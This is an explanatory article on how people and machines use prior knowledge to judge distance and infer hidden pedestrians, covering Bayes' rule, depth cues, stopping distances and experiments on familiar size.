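# Prior knowledge in perception: how people and machines infer hidden pedestrians and distance

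## Why does perception need knowledge the senses do not supply?

Perception is the process by which a person, animal or machine uses sensory signals to work out what is around it. In vision, these signals are rarely enough on their own, because many different scenes could send the same light to an eye or a camera. The perceiver has to choose among these scenes using what it already knows about the world. Researchers call this knowledge a prior, meaning what the perceiver takes to be likely before considering the current sensory evidence.

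A driver approaching a school sees a van at the kerb and, some way beyond it, a figure on the pavement. A child 1.2 m tall at a distance of 12 m casts an image of the same height as an adult 1.8 m tall at 18 m, so the height of the image does not tell the driver how far away the figure is. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for machines, since scenes of different scale can produce identical pictures. The van creates another difficulty because it is an occluder, an object that hides part of the scene. No light from the space behind it reaches the driver, so the view is the same whether or not a child is there.

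Prior knowledge supplies missing information in both of these problems, but much less is missing in the case of the figure. The figure's image ties its size to its distance, so anyone who knows one can work out the other, and a second eye or a change of viewpoint adds further evidence. For the space behind the van, the image shows only that whatever is there must fit, and sharper eyesight would not reveal more.

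### Unconscious inference and Bayes' rule

As a small boy, the German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz (1821–1894) mistook distant people for nearby dolls. In *Unconscious Inferences*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2012) quotes Helmholtz's recollection of walking past the garrison chapel in Potsdam, seeing people in the belfry, and asking his mother to reach up and get the dolls. He could make this mistake because a small object nearby and a large one far away can produce the same image.

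In an 1878 address, *The Facts in Perception*, Helmholtz described seeing as a kind of syllogism. The major premise is a rule learned from a long series of experiences that the person has since forgotten. The minor premise is a new sense impression, and the conclusion is what the person sees. He had earlier called these steps "unconscious inferences". By 1878 he was avoiding the phrase because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea he thought obscure and unjustified, but it remained in use. He compared perception to understanding a native language, which adults do instantly even though they cannot say from which examples they learned the words.

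The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science credits the idea to Ibn al-Haytham, who proposed it more than 800 years before Helmholtz. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz*, the physiologist Ewald Hering held that people are born with the ability to see things laid out in space, whereas Helmholtz thought they acquire it. In the twentieth century, James Gibson denied that perception involves inference at all, because he thought the light from a scene is rich enough to specify what is there. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science argues that this view makes it hard to explain ambiguous pictures, which flip between two readings. Gibson's view also works much better for the figure on the pavement than for the van. A moving driver receives a rich stream of images of everything visible, but those images may contain nothing about a child standing still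 behind the van.

The modern form of Helmholtz's idea is Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that gives the correct way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. Kersten, Mamassian and Yuille (2004), in *Object Perception as Bayesian Inference*, write it for vision with S for a possible state of the scene and I for the image:

p(S | I) = p(I | S) × p(S) / p(I)

Here p(S) is the prior, and p(I | S) is the likelihood, the probability of getting this image if the scene is S. Their product, divided by the overall probability of the image, is the posterior p(S | I), the probability that the scene is S given the image.

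Invented numbers can illustrate the rule. Suppose a child is behind a van like this one on 2 occasions in 100, and a ball rolls out on 1 occasion in 10 when a child is there and on 1 in 1,000 when nobody is. If a ball rolls out, the product of prior and likelihood is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 for "child" and 0.98 × 0.001 = 0.00098 for "nobody". The probability of a child therefore rises from 2% to 0.002 / 0.00298, or about 67%. If no ball appears, it falls slightly, to 1.8%. The sight of the van alone is equally likely whether or not a child is there, so it leaves the posterior equal to the prior. Drivers on a street are usually in this last situation, so their expectations about hidden people depend heavily on knowledge they gained elsewhere.

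Kersten and colleagues point out that the best choice depends on how serious each kind of error would be, as well as on what is most probable. At 2%, the most probable state of affairs is that nobody is there, and a driver who acted on that alone would keep going at 30 km/h and be right 98 times in 100. But driving 50 m at 20 km/h instead of 30 takes only three seconds longer, a small delay compared with the injury of a child, even at long odds. The van is therefore a latent hazard, a danger that has not appeared but that the scene makes likely enough to prepare for. A perceiver that passes on only its single best guess discards the small probability that someone is there, which the driver needs to decide whether to slow down.

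The Bayesian account is incomplete because Bayes' rule ranks hypotheses but does not produce them, an objection raised in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. A driver who never considers that a child might be there cannot judge how likely that is. Even an ideal observer, who makes the best possible guess from the evidence, will sometimes see illusions, because the best guess is right only on average.

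### Seen and then hidden, or never seen

Now suppose the driver saw a boy walk behind the van. The boy is as hidden as a child who was there all along, but the driver saw where he disappeared, which way he was walking and how fast. The driver has to use that evidence to estimate where the boy is while he is out of sight.

People have some ability to track moving objects they can't see. *Contribution of Visuospatial and Motion-Tracking to Invisible Motion* credits the psychologist Albert Michotte with observing that people still experience an object as moving after it passes behind a stationary screen, although it no longer casts an image on the retina. In *Quantifying tracking quality during occlusion with an integrated gaze metric*, participants had to keep their gaze on a target that vanished for up to 1.9 seconds, then reappeared at an unpredictable moment for a twentieth of a second with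 a small symbol to read. That target moved in a straight line at constant speed. A pedestrian behind a van is harder to track, because someone walking at 1.4 m/s needs about three and a half seconds to pass a five-metre van and may stop halfway or turn into the road.

Drivers also have to remember this kind of evidence. In *The 'Saw but Forgot' error*, Robbins, Allen and colleagues (2019) had people drive up to a crossroads in a simulator while two vehicles approached from the sides. On some trials the screens went white and the drivers had to say what had been approaching. In the first of three experiments, drivers left out one of the two vehicles on 7.4% of test trials, and 14 of the 20 omissions were motorcycles. Across the experiments, drivers failed to report an approaching motorcycle on 13% to 18% of occasions, often after looking straight at it. How long they had looked made no difference,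 but drivers who had made several head movements since looking at the motorcycle were more likely to leave it out. Robbins and colleagues suggest that the later glances interfered with short-term memory, but acknowledge that it is difficult to tell forgetting from a failure to notice.

If a driver never saw a hidden child, memory can't help, and only prior knowledge can suggest that the child might be there. Human vision may work against that knowledge. *The illusion of absence* (Ekroll, Svalebjørg and colleagues, 2021) describes a compelling impression that the space behind an occluder is empty. In one of the experiments it reviews, a thin vertical strip hid the support that a pencil rested on. Observers saw the pencil float, although they had already seen the support. Magicians exploit the same effect when they produce a coin from behind a thumb.

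The proposed explanation is itself a prior. The visual system seems to assume that the view does not depend on a coincidence, such as an object being hidden exactly behind a narrow strip. If so, the illusion should be stronger when the occluder covers less of the background, and experiments in *The illusory perception of occluded space as empty* found that it is. The roof pillar beside a windscreen is therefore more likely to cause the illusion than a van, because people tend to realise that they cannot see past something that large. Ekroll and colleagues present the link to road accidents as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

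### What sensors measure and what a network learns

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that arrives from each direction, but not how far the light has travelled, so distance is as ambiguous for a camera as it is for the eye. Lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their reflections, measures distance directly. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond, so an echo after 80 nanoseconds has covered 24 m there and back, which puts the reflecting surface 12 m away. Liu and colleagues note that lidar readings are sparse, and noisy for distant or moving things; in KITTI, a widely used set of driving recordings, only about 5% of the pixels in an image have a measured depth. Even so, lidar largely removes the ambiguity about the figure on the pavement. But laser light, like daylight, can't pass through the sheet metal of the van, so even a car with the best lidar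 on the market has to rely on a prior to infer what is behind the van.

Software can acquire a prior without anyone writing one down. A neural network is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one to estimate distance, engineers show it many images, compare its outputs with the true distances (often from lidar), and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce the error. When an image is ambiguous, no setting of the weights can be right every time, so training settles on whatever keeps the error lowest over the whole collection. Suppose ten training images contain an identical patch, which is 10 m away in nine of them and 30 m away in the tenth. If training penalises the square of the error, the best single answer is the average, 12 m. If it penalises the absolute size of the error, the best answer is 10 m. Either way, the network has acquired an expectation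 from the frequencies in the data. It is in much the same position as Helmholtz's speaker, who knows the words but has forgotten the examples. *Embodied Spatial Intelligence* (2025) points out that such a network does not need to recover every scene that geometry allows, only the kinds that typically occur.

It can be hard to tell which regularity a network has learned. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained a small network to judge the speed and direction of moving photographs, with all eight directions equally common. Many of its units still responded most strongly to horizontal and vertical motion, as neurons in the visual cortex do. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees and trained a new network, the preference moved to the diagonals. When they trained on random dots, which have no orientation, it disappeared. The bias came from the vertical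 and horizontal lines in ordinary photographs, not from how things move. A driving network may likewise have learned a different regularity from the one its engineers suppose, and only tests that change the data and observe the behaviour can show which one it learned.

### Why foresight matters: stopping distance

A vehicle that has to stop travels first at full speed while the driver or the system reacts, and then at falling speed while it brakes. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the distance is

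d = v × t + v² / (2a)

The table uses a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, and compares a driver who reacts in one second with an automatic system that reacts in 0.3 seconds. Both reaction times are illustrative.

| | Speed | Reaction time | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 30 km/h | 1.0 s | 8.3 m | 5.0 m | 13.3 m |
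| Driver who has slowed | 20 km/h | 1.0 s | 5.6 m | 2.2 m | 7.8 m |
| Fast system | 30 km/h | 0.3 s | 2.5 m | 5.0 m | 7.5 m |

If a child steps out from behind the van 8 m ahead, the driver at 30 km/h covers those 8 m before the brakes act and hits the child at full speed. The driver who has already slowed to 20 km/h stops just short of the child, as does the fast-reacting system, which has not slowed beforehand. Quick reactions and anticipatory slowing, which means reducing speed before a hidden road user becomes visible, can therefore substitute for each other.

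Faster reactions can substitute for lower speed only up to a point. At 30 km/h, braking alone takes 5 m, so if the child steps out 4 m ahead, even a system with instant reactions hits the child at about 13 km/h. A driver who had slowed to 10 km/h, with the same one-second reaction as before, would stop in 3.3 m. At very short range only a lower speed helps, and the vehicle has to slow down before the child is visible.

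### Three meanings of "matching" human perception

Whether a machine matches human perception depends on what is compared. One measure is accuracy, such as whether the machine's distance estimates are as close to the truth as a person's. A car with lidar can do well on this measure for everything in view without knowing how tall children are.

Another question is whether the machine uses the same knowledge as people to reach its answers. Shared mistakes are often better evidence of this than shared successes. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained networks to judge how much light the surfaces in artificial scenes reflect under uneven lighting. The networks learned the task but also made systematic errors of the kind people make when a grey patch looks lighter or darker because of its surroundings. A network could share people's knowledge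 in this sense and still be less accurate than they are.

The last comparison is whether a system behaves as safely as a person, which is what matters to the child. A system can do this without human accuracy or human knowledge if something else makes up the difference. The fast system in the table has no information that children are common near schools. It is still as safe as the careful driver when the child appears 8 m ahead, but not when the child appears 4 m ahead.

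## How can distance be judged from a single view?

From the height of its image alone, the figure on the pavement could be a child 12 m away or an adult 18 m away. But drivers usually also see the surface it stands on and the kerbs and parked cars around it, and their view changes as they move. The surroundings and the movement provide monocular cues, which are information about distance available to one eye or one camera. Oxford University Press's *Monocular Depth Cues* covers seven that work even in a photograph, and says that none is always available or reliable.

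Each cue depends on an assumption about the world. Most of these assumptions, such as that the ground is flat, apply to any object. But to use familiar size, the known physical size of a kind of object, the perceiver has to recognise the object first. Some cues give metric depth, which is distance in metres, while others give only relative depth, which is the layout of a scene up to an unknown overall scale.

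| Cue | What has to be true | Must the perceiver recognise the object? | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | Objects are opaque | No | Order only |
| Angle below the horizon | Flat ground, known eye height, visible base | No | Metres |
| Horizon ratio | Flat ground, known eye height, visible base | No | The object's height in metres |
| Texture and perspective | Even texture, parallel edges | Only to turn ratios into metres | Ratios of distances |
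| Haze | Evenly hazy air | No | Rough relative distance |
| Familiar size | The object has the usual size for its kind | Yes | Metres |
| Motion parallax | The object is still, own speed known | No | Metres |
| Optical expansion | Steady approach on a collision course | No | Seconds until contact |

Overlap is the simplest cue to distance. If a van's outline interrupts a pedestrian's, the van is nearer. This works as well at 300 m as at 3 m, but it doesn't show whether the pedestrian is one metre behind the van or fifty.

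### The ground and the horizon

On flat ground, the farther away an object stands, the closer its base appears to the horizon. If the driver's eyes are at height h above the road, and the line of sight to the object's base slopes down at an angle θ below the horizon, the distance along the ground is

d = h / tan θ

A driver's eyes are about 1.2 m above the road in an ordinary car. If a pedestrian's feet appear 2.29 degrees below the horizon, the distance is the eye height divided by the tangent of that angle, or 1.2 / 0.04 = 30 m. An error of 0.2 degrees in the angle, less than half the apparent width of the full moon, changes the answer to 27.6 m or 32.9 m. At 10 m, the same error changes the answer by only about 0.3 m. At 60 m, it gives anything from 51 m to 73 m, because the error in distance grows roughly with the square of the distance.

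The cue also fails if the ground is not flat. Suppose the road is level under the car but 30 cm higher where the pedestrian stands, 30 m away. The pedestrian's feet are then 0.9 m below the driver's eye level, and a driver who assumes flat ground will judge the distance to be 40 m.

When the assumption holds, the driver can tell that the child is closer than the adult. The child's feet, 12 m away, appear 5.7 degrees below the horizon, and the adult's feet, 18 m away, appear 3.8 degrees below it. But the driver has to see their feet to judge distance this way, and a parked car often hides them.

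In a 2001 experiment described in innovations-report's *New angle on vision*, Ooi, Wu and He tested whether people judge distance using the angle between the horizon and an object on the ground. Volunteers looked through prisms that increased this angle. When they threw beanbags at the object or tried to walk to it blindfolded, they behaved as if it were nearer than it was. After 20 minutes with the prisms, they judged distances correctly again. When they took the prisms off, they temporarily overestimated distances, so their brains had evidently recalibrated the relation between angle and distance.

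Prisms also make the ground appear to slope, and some of the volunteers leaned forward to compensate. Williams and Durgin (2015), in *Direct manipulation of perceived angular declination affects perceived size and distance*, avoided this with lenses that shrank vertical angles to 71% of their true size but left the horizon in place. For a target 6 m away, the ground formula predicts that the lenses increase apparent distance by 41%. People who looked at an upright square through the lenses judged it about a third wider than people who looked through an empty tube did. That fits an increase in apparent distance, since a more distant object has to be wider to fill the same angle. In a second experiment, the target lay flat on the floor and some participants threw a beanbag at it. Their throws averaged 4.9 m with the lenses and 3.7 m without, a difference of 32%. Spoken estimates were 23% greater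 with the lenses, but only 19 of the 83 participants across both experiments gave them, so that difference could be chance.

The effect doesn't appear in every setting. In *Angle of declination manipulations and their effects on distance judgments*, Kuhl, Thompson and Creem-Regehr (2008) tilted the virtual world in a headset upwards by 5.7 degrees, which should have made targets on the floor look farther away. People walked 84% of the true distance with the tilt and 80% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people may adapt quickly to the tilt, or that a headset makes them less certain which direction is level. A target's angle below the horizon is useful only to someone who knows where the horizon is, and researchers have not settled how people locate it.

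People judge distance much more accurately when they can use the ground. Ooi, He and Wu (2004) report in *Perceiving distance accurately by a directional process of integrating ground information* that people cannot accurately judge the distance of an object by itself beyond 2 or 3 m, but can do so up to 20 m on flat terrain. In *Angular declination and the dynamic perception of egocentric distance*, Gajewski, Philbeck and colleagues (2014) found that an object's angle below the horizon helps from the first glimpse. Judgements improved when the glimpse lasted 220 milliseconds, about as long as the eye rests on one spot, and improved again if people had previewed the room for 15 seconds. A driver who has been watching the road should therefore get more from a quick glance than one who has just looked up from a phone.

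The horizon also gives an object's height. On level ground it crosses every upright object at the height of the observer's eyes, so

height = eye height × (angle from base to top) / (angle from base to horizon)

The pedestrian 30 m away covers 3.25 degrees from feet to head, and the feet are 2.29 degrees below the horizon. The driver's eyes are 1.2 m above the road, so the pedestrian's height is 1.2 × 3.25 / 2.29 = 1.7 m. The driver can judge this height without knowing that the object is a person or how far away it is. For this driver, the head of a child 1.2 m tall lies on the horizon at any distance, while an adult's head rises above it.

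People's judgements fit this geometry. Bertamini, Yang and Proffitt (1998), in *Relative size perception at a distance is best at eye level*, asked people to compare the sizes of two objects 23.8 m and 30.5 m away, in a hallway and outdoors. Participants were most accurate when the objects' heights were close to their own eye level. It is less clear whether they located the horizon precisely or only roughly.

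### The road surface, haze and familiar size

A road narrows in the image as it recedes. If its edges are really parallel, a place where it appears a third as wide is three times as far away. Texture works similarly. Sinauer's *Sensation & Perception, 4e* illustrates it with a photograph of cups on a brick surface, in which the more distant bricks appear smaller and higher in the picture. To get a distance in metres from either cue, the driver needs further knowledge, such as that a lane is about 3.5 m wide. If the road itself gets narrower, a driver who assumes parallel edges will overestimate the distance.

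Lengths along the road shrink much faster with distance in the image than widths across it. A painted dash 3 m long covers 1.6 degrees of the driver's view if it starts 10 m ahead, but only 0.2 degrees if it starts 30 m ahead. Its apparent length shrinks by a factor of more than seven, while its apparent width shrinks by a factor of three.

Haze reduces the contrast of distant objects because air scatters light. Contrast falls by a constant proportion with every metre, so after a distance d it is e^(−βd) times its original value, where β measures how hazy the air is. On a clear day with 20 km visibility, a pedestrian 30 m away loses less than half a percent of contrast, so contrast is useless for judging that distance. In fog with 100 m visibility, the loss is about 60%. A driver who relied on contrast alone and did not allow for the fog would think the pedestrian was much farther away than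 30 m.

Familiar size gives distance directly. For an object of height H whose image covers an angle of α radians, the distance is approximately

d = H / α

The pedestrian's image covers about 3.2 degrees, or 0.0567 radians. If the driver assumes a height of 1.7 m, the distance is 1.7 / 0.0567 = 30 m. For an adult 1.55 m tall it would be 27 m, and for one 1.85 m tall, 33 m. These errors grow only in proportion to distance, so beyond about 30 m familiar size can be more precise than the angle below the horizon. But the driver has to categorize the figure correctly. If it is a child 1.2 m tall, the true distance is 21 m, and the driver has 9 m less to stop in than estimated. Psychologists still disagree about whether knowing an object's size changes how far away it looks or only how far away people conclude it is.

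### Movement

As a car moves forward, stationary objects beside its path slide outwards across the driver's view, and near ones slide faster than far ones. This is motion parallax. If the car travels at speed v, an object at distance d and at an angle φ from the direction of travel moves across the view at

ω = v × sin φ / d

When a car travels at 30 km/h (8.3 m/s), the image of a pedestrian 30 m ahead and 3 m to the side of its path moves outwards at about 1.6 degrees per second. The image of a lamp post in the same direction but twice as far away moves at half that rate. A driver who knows the car's speed can convert these rates into distances in metres.

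This formula works only if the pedestrian is standing still. If the pedestrian walks towards the car's path at 0.83 m/s, this inward movement cancels the outward slide. The pedestrian's direction from the car then stays constant, and the formula would put the pedestrian infinitely far away, even though the two will reach the same point in 3.6 seconds. Cutting, Vishton and Braren (1995), in *How We Avoid Collisions With Stationary and Moving Obstacles*, studied such cases using animations of walking through a sparse wood. They argue that people recognise a coming collision by the constant direction of the moving obstacle, and recognise that they will miss it by a change in its direction.

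Optical expansion indicates when a collision will happen. As the car approaches, the pedestrian's image grows. Dividing its angular size θ by its rate of growth gives a quantity called tau, the time until contact at the present speed:

τ = θ / (rate of growth of θ)

When a car is 30 m from a pedestrian and approaching at 30 km/h, the pedestrian's image is 3.25 degrees tall and grows by 0.90 degrees per second, so τ, the ratio of the two, is 3.6 seconds. The driver doesn't need to know the pedestrian's size, the distance or the car's speed to estimate τ. Multiplying τ by the car's speed gives the distance, 30 m. Cutting and colleagues point out that τ is relevant only once the observer knows that a collision is coming.

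Tau is also useless if the image grows too slowly for the observer to notice. A team at Royal Holloway, University of London, measured this limit in 2011 from the point of view of a pedestrian. Someone who needs t seconds to cross a road has to judge a car that is t seconds away. If the car has width S and speed v, its image grows at

rate of growth = S / (v × t²)

For the same arrival time, a faster car appears to grow more slowly because it is farther away. A car 1.725 m wide and five seconds away grows by 0.44 degrees per second at 20 mph (32 km/h), but by only 0.30 degrees per second at 30 mph (48 km/h).

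The team showed 27 adults and 111 children aged 6 to 11 a realistic image of a car for a fifth of a second and asked whether it had grown or stayed the same size. When people looked straight at a car that only grew, the slowest growth they could reliably detect averaged 0.165 degrees per second at ages 6 to 7, 0.105 at ages 10 to 11, and 0.063 in adults. When the image also drifted sideways, as it would if the pedestrian's head were moving, the slowest detectable growth rose to between 0.33 and 0.36 degrees per second for the three groups of children and to 0.22 for adults. With a five-second crossing, children could reliably detect an approaching car only below about 25 mph (40 km/h), while adults managed close to 40 mph (64 km/h). Traffic outside the children's schools averaged 34 mph (55 km/h).

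A child at a real kerb can watch for longer than a fifth of a second, so these figures may exaggerate the difficulty. Still, a driver should not assume that a child who has looked towards the car knows it is coming.

### What a second eye adds at 30 m

Two eyes about 6.3 cm apart receive slightly different images. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction at a distance of about d, and the difference between the images is δ radians, the gap in depth between the objects is approximately

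Δd = δ × d² / 0.063

Under ideal conditions, the best observers can detect a difference of about 5 arcseconds between the two eyes' views, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree. At 30 m, this lets them detect a gap in depth of 35 cm between two objects. An observer with a threshold of 20 arcseconds needs a gap of 1.4 m at 30 m and 15 m at 100 m. Two-eyed vision can therefore help a driver see whether a pedestrian 30 m away is in front of a lamp post or behind it.

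Two-eyed vision is much less helpful for judging the distance from the driver to the pedestrian. At 30 m, the lines of sight from the two eyes meet at an angle of only 0.12 degrees. An error of 0.03 degrees in that angle would change the estimate to 24 m or 40 m, depending on the direction of the error. A driver therefore needs other cues to establish the scale, and two-eyed vision can then refine the layout.

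### What people see when cues are missing

In a dark room with one point of light, almost all of these cues are missing, yet people typically see the light as 2 to 4 m away. If they see two lights side by side, they tend to judge them equally far away. *A statistical explanation of visual space* (2003), by Zhiyong Yang and Dale Purves of Duke University, proposes that people rely on a prior that reflects how far away things usually are. Yang and Purves used a laser range-finder to measure the distance to every visible surface from about a hundred places in a forest, on the university campus and inside its buildings. Duke Health's *Laser Measurements Reveal Biological Basis of Distance Perception* reports that the average distance was 2 to 4 m, the same range at which people typically see the single light. The measurements also matched other biases, including the effects of eye level and of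 dips or humps in the ground.

Yang and Purves were explaining biases that psychologists already knew, and it is easier to fit a known result than to predict a new one. Kemp, Xu and Cropper (2026), in *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion*, made a new prediction from the same idea. People standing with their backs to a lighthouse sometimes see its beams as coming from another lighthouse, far away in front of them. Kemp and colleagues built a prior from laser scans of 76 outdoor scenes. The prior implies that people underestimate the distance of the far parts of the beam, and that the illusion should begin about 67 m in front of a lighthouse 30 m high. A virtual-reality experiment supported the prediction. But the 67 m figure depends on choices in the model, and other reasonable choices gave 54 m or 120 m.

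The ground also influences what people see in the dark. *Perception of distance during self-motion depends on the brain's internal model* (Zhou, He and Ooi, 2025) proposes that the brain represents an invisible floor as a surface that curves upwards with distance, and that people see a dim light where their line of sight meets this surface. Eight observers judged lights to be nearer after walking 1.5 m forward in the dark than when they had started from the same spot. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the imagined surface had stayed where the walk began. Adding a few faint lights on the floor made judgements more accurate, so the brain seems to combine its default surface with the available evidence.

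### Combining the cues

Several cues usually give slightly different answers. Suppose the angle below the horizon puts a pedestrian at 28 m, with a typical error σ of 3 m, and familiar size gives 31 m, with a typical error of 2 m. If the errors are independent and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, the best estimate is an average in which each cue has a weight proportional to its reliability, 1/σ²:

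weight of cue i = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all cues)

Here the reliabilities are 1/9 and 1/4, so the weights are 0.31 and 0.69 and the combined distance is 30.1 m. Its typical error is the square root of 1 / (1/9 + 1/4), or 1.7 m, which is smaller than either cue's error alone. This weighting follows from Bayes' rule, and a prior enters it as one more term with its own reliability. In daylight the other terms outweigh the prior, but in a dark room the estimate depends mostly on the prior because there is little other information.

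The rule works well when the cues disagree slightly, but it can mislead when an assumption is wrong. Suppose a driver mistakes a child 21 m away for an adult. The ground angle gives 21 m and familiar size gives 30 m. With the same weights as before, the average is 27 m, which is 6 m too far. A sensible perceiver would notice the conflict and reconsider whether the figure is an adult. The cues also share sources of error. If the driver misjudges where the horizon is, both the angle to the feet and the horizon ratio will be wrong, so agreement between them will be little evidence that the distance is right.

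A more basic objection is that people often don't seem to make the best use of the evidence. *Do Explicit Estimates of Angular Declination Become Ungrounded* discusses a theory that people exaggerate angles below the horizon by a factor of about 1.5. A driver would then perceive a point 2.29 degrees below the horizon as 3.4 degrees below it, and judge a distance of 30 m to be 20 m. But *From pictures to reality* notes that blindfolded walkers accurately reach targets up to 25 m away, so a bias in spoken or conscious judgements need not affect how people act.

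The same article reports that people who walked accurately to each of two objects between 2 and 15 m away nevertheless underestimated the gap between them. This is harder to reconcile with a single weighted estimate, because if the brain held one estimate of distance for each object, the perceived gap should be the difference between those estimates. Drivers can see this foreshortening in the dashed lines on a road, which appear to get shorter with distance although they are all the same length.

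Todd and Norman (2003), in *The visual perception of 3-D shape from multiple cues*, question whether people perceive metric structure at all. Some judgements do not require it. For example, an observer can tell which of two parallel gaps is longer even if the whole scene appears stretched or squashed in depth. Norman, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *The visual perception of long outdoor distances*, tested 16 adults beside a university street and found that they perceived distances as compressed. Earlier studies of long distances had reached opposite conclusions.

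Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that the best estimate is sometimes biased. If depth cues are weak and the brain expects shallow scenes, people should see less depth than there is, and models with such a prior reproduce some of the errors. But a researcher who is free to choose the prior can explain almost any error after the fact. The laser measurements provide a stricter test because they fix the prior before anyone compares the model with human judgements.

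## Does knowing an object's size change how far away it looks?

Perception textbooks list familiar size as a depth cue, but psychologists disagree about whether vision uses it. Knowing how tall people are may make a pedestrian look nearer or farther, or it may change only the distance an observer reports when asked. People can know how far away an object is without seeing it at that distance, as with the moon, which is about 384,000 km away.

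*Examining the Role of Familiarity in the Perception of Depth* (Mischenko, Negishi and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea that known size affects perceived distance to the philosopher George Berkeley. He suggested in 1709 that people learn how big and how far away things are through touch, and can later judge distance by sight from a remembered size. The paper counts more than 30 studies from the previous 70 years that report such an effect. Many of these studies asked people directly how far away something was and let them look for as long as they liked, which gave them time to reason.

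### Playing cards in the dark

In 1951 the psychologist William Ittelson showed people playing cards in the dark, one at a time and to one eye. Some cards were half or twice the normal size. A half-size card casts the same image as a normal card twice as far away, and people judged the half-size cards to be farther away and the double-size cards to be nearer. In 1953 the psychologists C. B. and J. Hochberg objected that Ittelson's observers may have worked out where a normal card would have to be to look that small, and reported that distance (as recounted in Granrud, Haake and Yonas, 1985, *Infants' sensitivity to familiar size*).

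Later work strengthened this objection. *Problems in Depth Perception* (Gogel and Mertens, 1966) describes an experiment in which a psychologist named Baird told people that a strip of light in a dark room was 12 inches (30 cm) long. Their distance estimates varied widely, but on average they came close to the distance implied by that length. Being told the length once produced the same pattern as years of handling playing cards, so people can evidently produce it by reasoning.

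Walter Gogel, who worked at the US Federal Aviation Agency, also suspected that people in these experiments were comparing images. Someone who sees a small card after a large one can guess that the card has moved away, without knowing how big playing cards are, so only the first card a person sees is a fair test. In an earlier experiment, Gogel, Hartman and Harker had shown groups of 20 people a seven of spades in the dark and asked them to state its distance and throw darts to indicate it. On the first presentation, the size of the image did not affect how far away the card looked. Differences appeared only when the same people saw several image sizes in succession. Gogel and Mertens suggest that familiar size may reveal the depth between two objects without revealing how far away either is.

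William Epstein got a different result when he showed separate groups of 15 people a photograph of a dime, a quarter or a half-dollar, all at 135 cm and with the same image size. On average, people judged each coin to be roughly where a real one would produce an image of that size. They indicated the distance using other visible objects, and Gogel and Mertens object that this gave them something to compare the coin with. Epstein got similar results when he repeated the experiment without visual matching. But he had first trained his participants with coin-sized discs, and Gogel and Mertens think these also gave them something to compare the coins with.

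Gogel thought that when a familiar object casts an image of the wrong size, people mostly see an undersized or oversized object, not a normal one at an unusual distance. In his view, they report that an undersized card is farther away than it looks to them because they expect distant things to look smaller.

### Measuring apparent distance without asking for it

One way round conscious reasoning is to measure something that people would not think to adjust. A sideways head movement produces motion parallax. If a stationary object looks nearer or farther than it is, the parallax doesn't match its apparent distance, and the object seems to move. For a head movement K, a true distance D and an apparent distance D′,

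apparent movement = K × (1 − D′ / D)

Suppose a card is 2 m away and the observer's head moves 10 cm to the right. If the card looks 2 m away, it seems to stay still. If it looks 1 m away, it seems to move 5 cm to the right, and if it looks 4 m away, it seems to move 10 cm to the left. An experimenter can therefore calculate the apparent distance from the movement people report. Few observers would know which movement to report to support a particular distance.

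*The Familiar-Size Cue to Depth under Reduced-Cue Viewing Conditions* (Predebon and Woolley, 1994) reports five experiments that compared this head-motion procedure with spoken estimates. People looked with one eye at stationary familiar objects in the dark. Familiar size influenced their spoken estimates of distance, but it did not determine the depth that the head-motion procedure measured. Predebon and Woolley conclude that thinking, not seeing, explains most of the effect on spoken estimates. However, parallax from the head motion is also evidence of the true distance, so the result could mean either that familiar size does not affect vision or only that parallax outweighs it.

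*Familiarity with an Object's Size Influences the Perceived Size of Its Image* (Smeets, Weijs and Brenner, 2022) describes a study in which people reached for a matchbox that resembled a brand sold in large boxes. They grasped it as if it were a larger box farther away. The effect therefore appears in people's movements as well as in what they say, although they may have reached for where they had concluded the box was rather than where it looked to be.

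Smeets and colleagues asked 63 people which of two pictures was larger on a screen. People judged a picture of a soccer ball to be about 5% larger than a grey disc of the same size. With coins, the bias was under 2% and in the opposite direction, so the smaller denomination looked larger. Knowing an object's real size can therefore slightly distort the judged size of its image, in a direction that varies with the kind of object. The distance formula treats this image size as given.

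### Russian and Japanese coins

Mischenko and colleagues began with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. In nine of these studies, people looked with one eye at a single familiar object and estimated its distance. For each additional metre of distance implied by the object's normal size, their estimates rose by about 0.75 metres. The estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 35% of the implied distance. Only two studies of the gap in depth between two objects met the criteria, and in those the reported gap was about 0.38 of the implied one.

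The team then designed two experiments to rule out two other explanations for such results. People might have reasoned consciously about distance, or they might have responded to differences between the familiar objects other than size. In one earlier study, for example, the pictures of golf balls had more contrast than the pictures of tennis balls, and higher contrast can itself make something look nearer.

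The participants were 40 students in Russia who had never visited Japan and 40 in Japan who had never visited Russia. Both groups saw the same pictures of Russian and Japanese coins. Any peculiarity of the pictures would affect both groups equally, but each group knew only its own country's coins.

Every coin was the same size on the screen, 1.95 degrees across. A real 5-rouble coin is 2.5 cm wide and a 1-rouble coin 2.05 cm. If familiar size affects perceived depth, a Russian should see the 5-rouble coin as 73 cm away and the 1-rouble coin as 60 cm away. Participants sat in a dark room and looked through a small hole. In one experiment three coins appeared side by side for 0.3 seconds, and in the other they appeared one after another for 0.2 seconds each. A noise pattern then masked any lingering image, and participants chose one of four possible depth orders.

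Guessing would give the right answer 25% of the time. From the meta-analysis, Mischenko and colleagues calculated that people who knew the coins should be right 32% to 39% of the time, depending on the coins. But neither group did reliably better with its own coins than with the foreign ones, and the effect of familiarity was virtually zero in both experiments. The results of the two experiments were 3.4 and 3.8 times as likely if familiarity had no effect as if it had one. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially thought both possibilities equally likely should be about 77% to 79% sure, after either experiment alone, that there was no effect.

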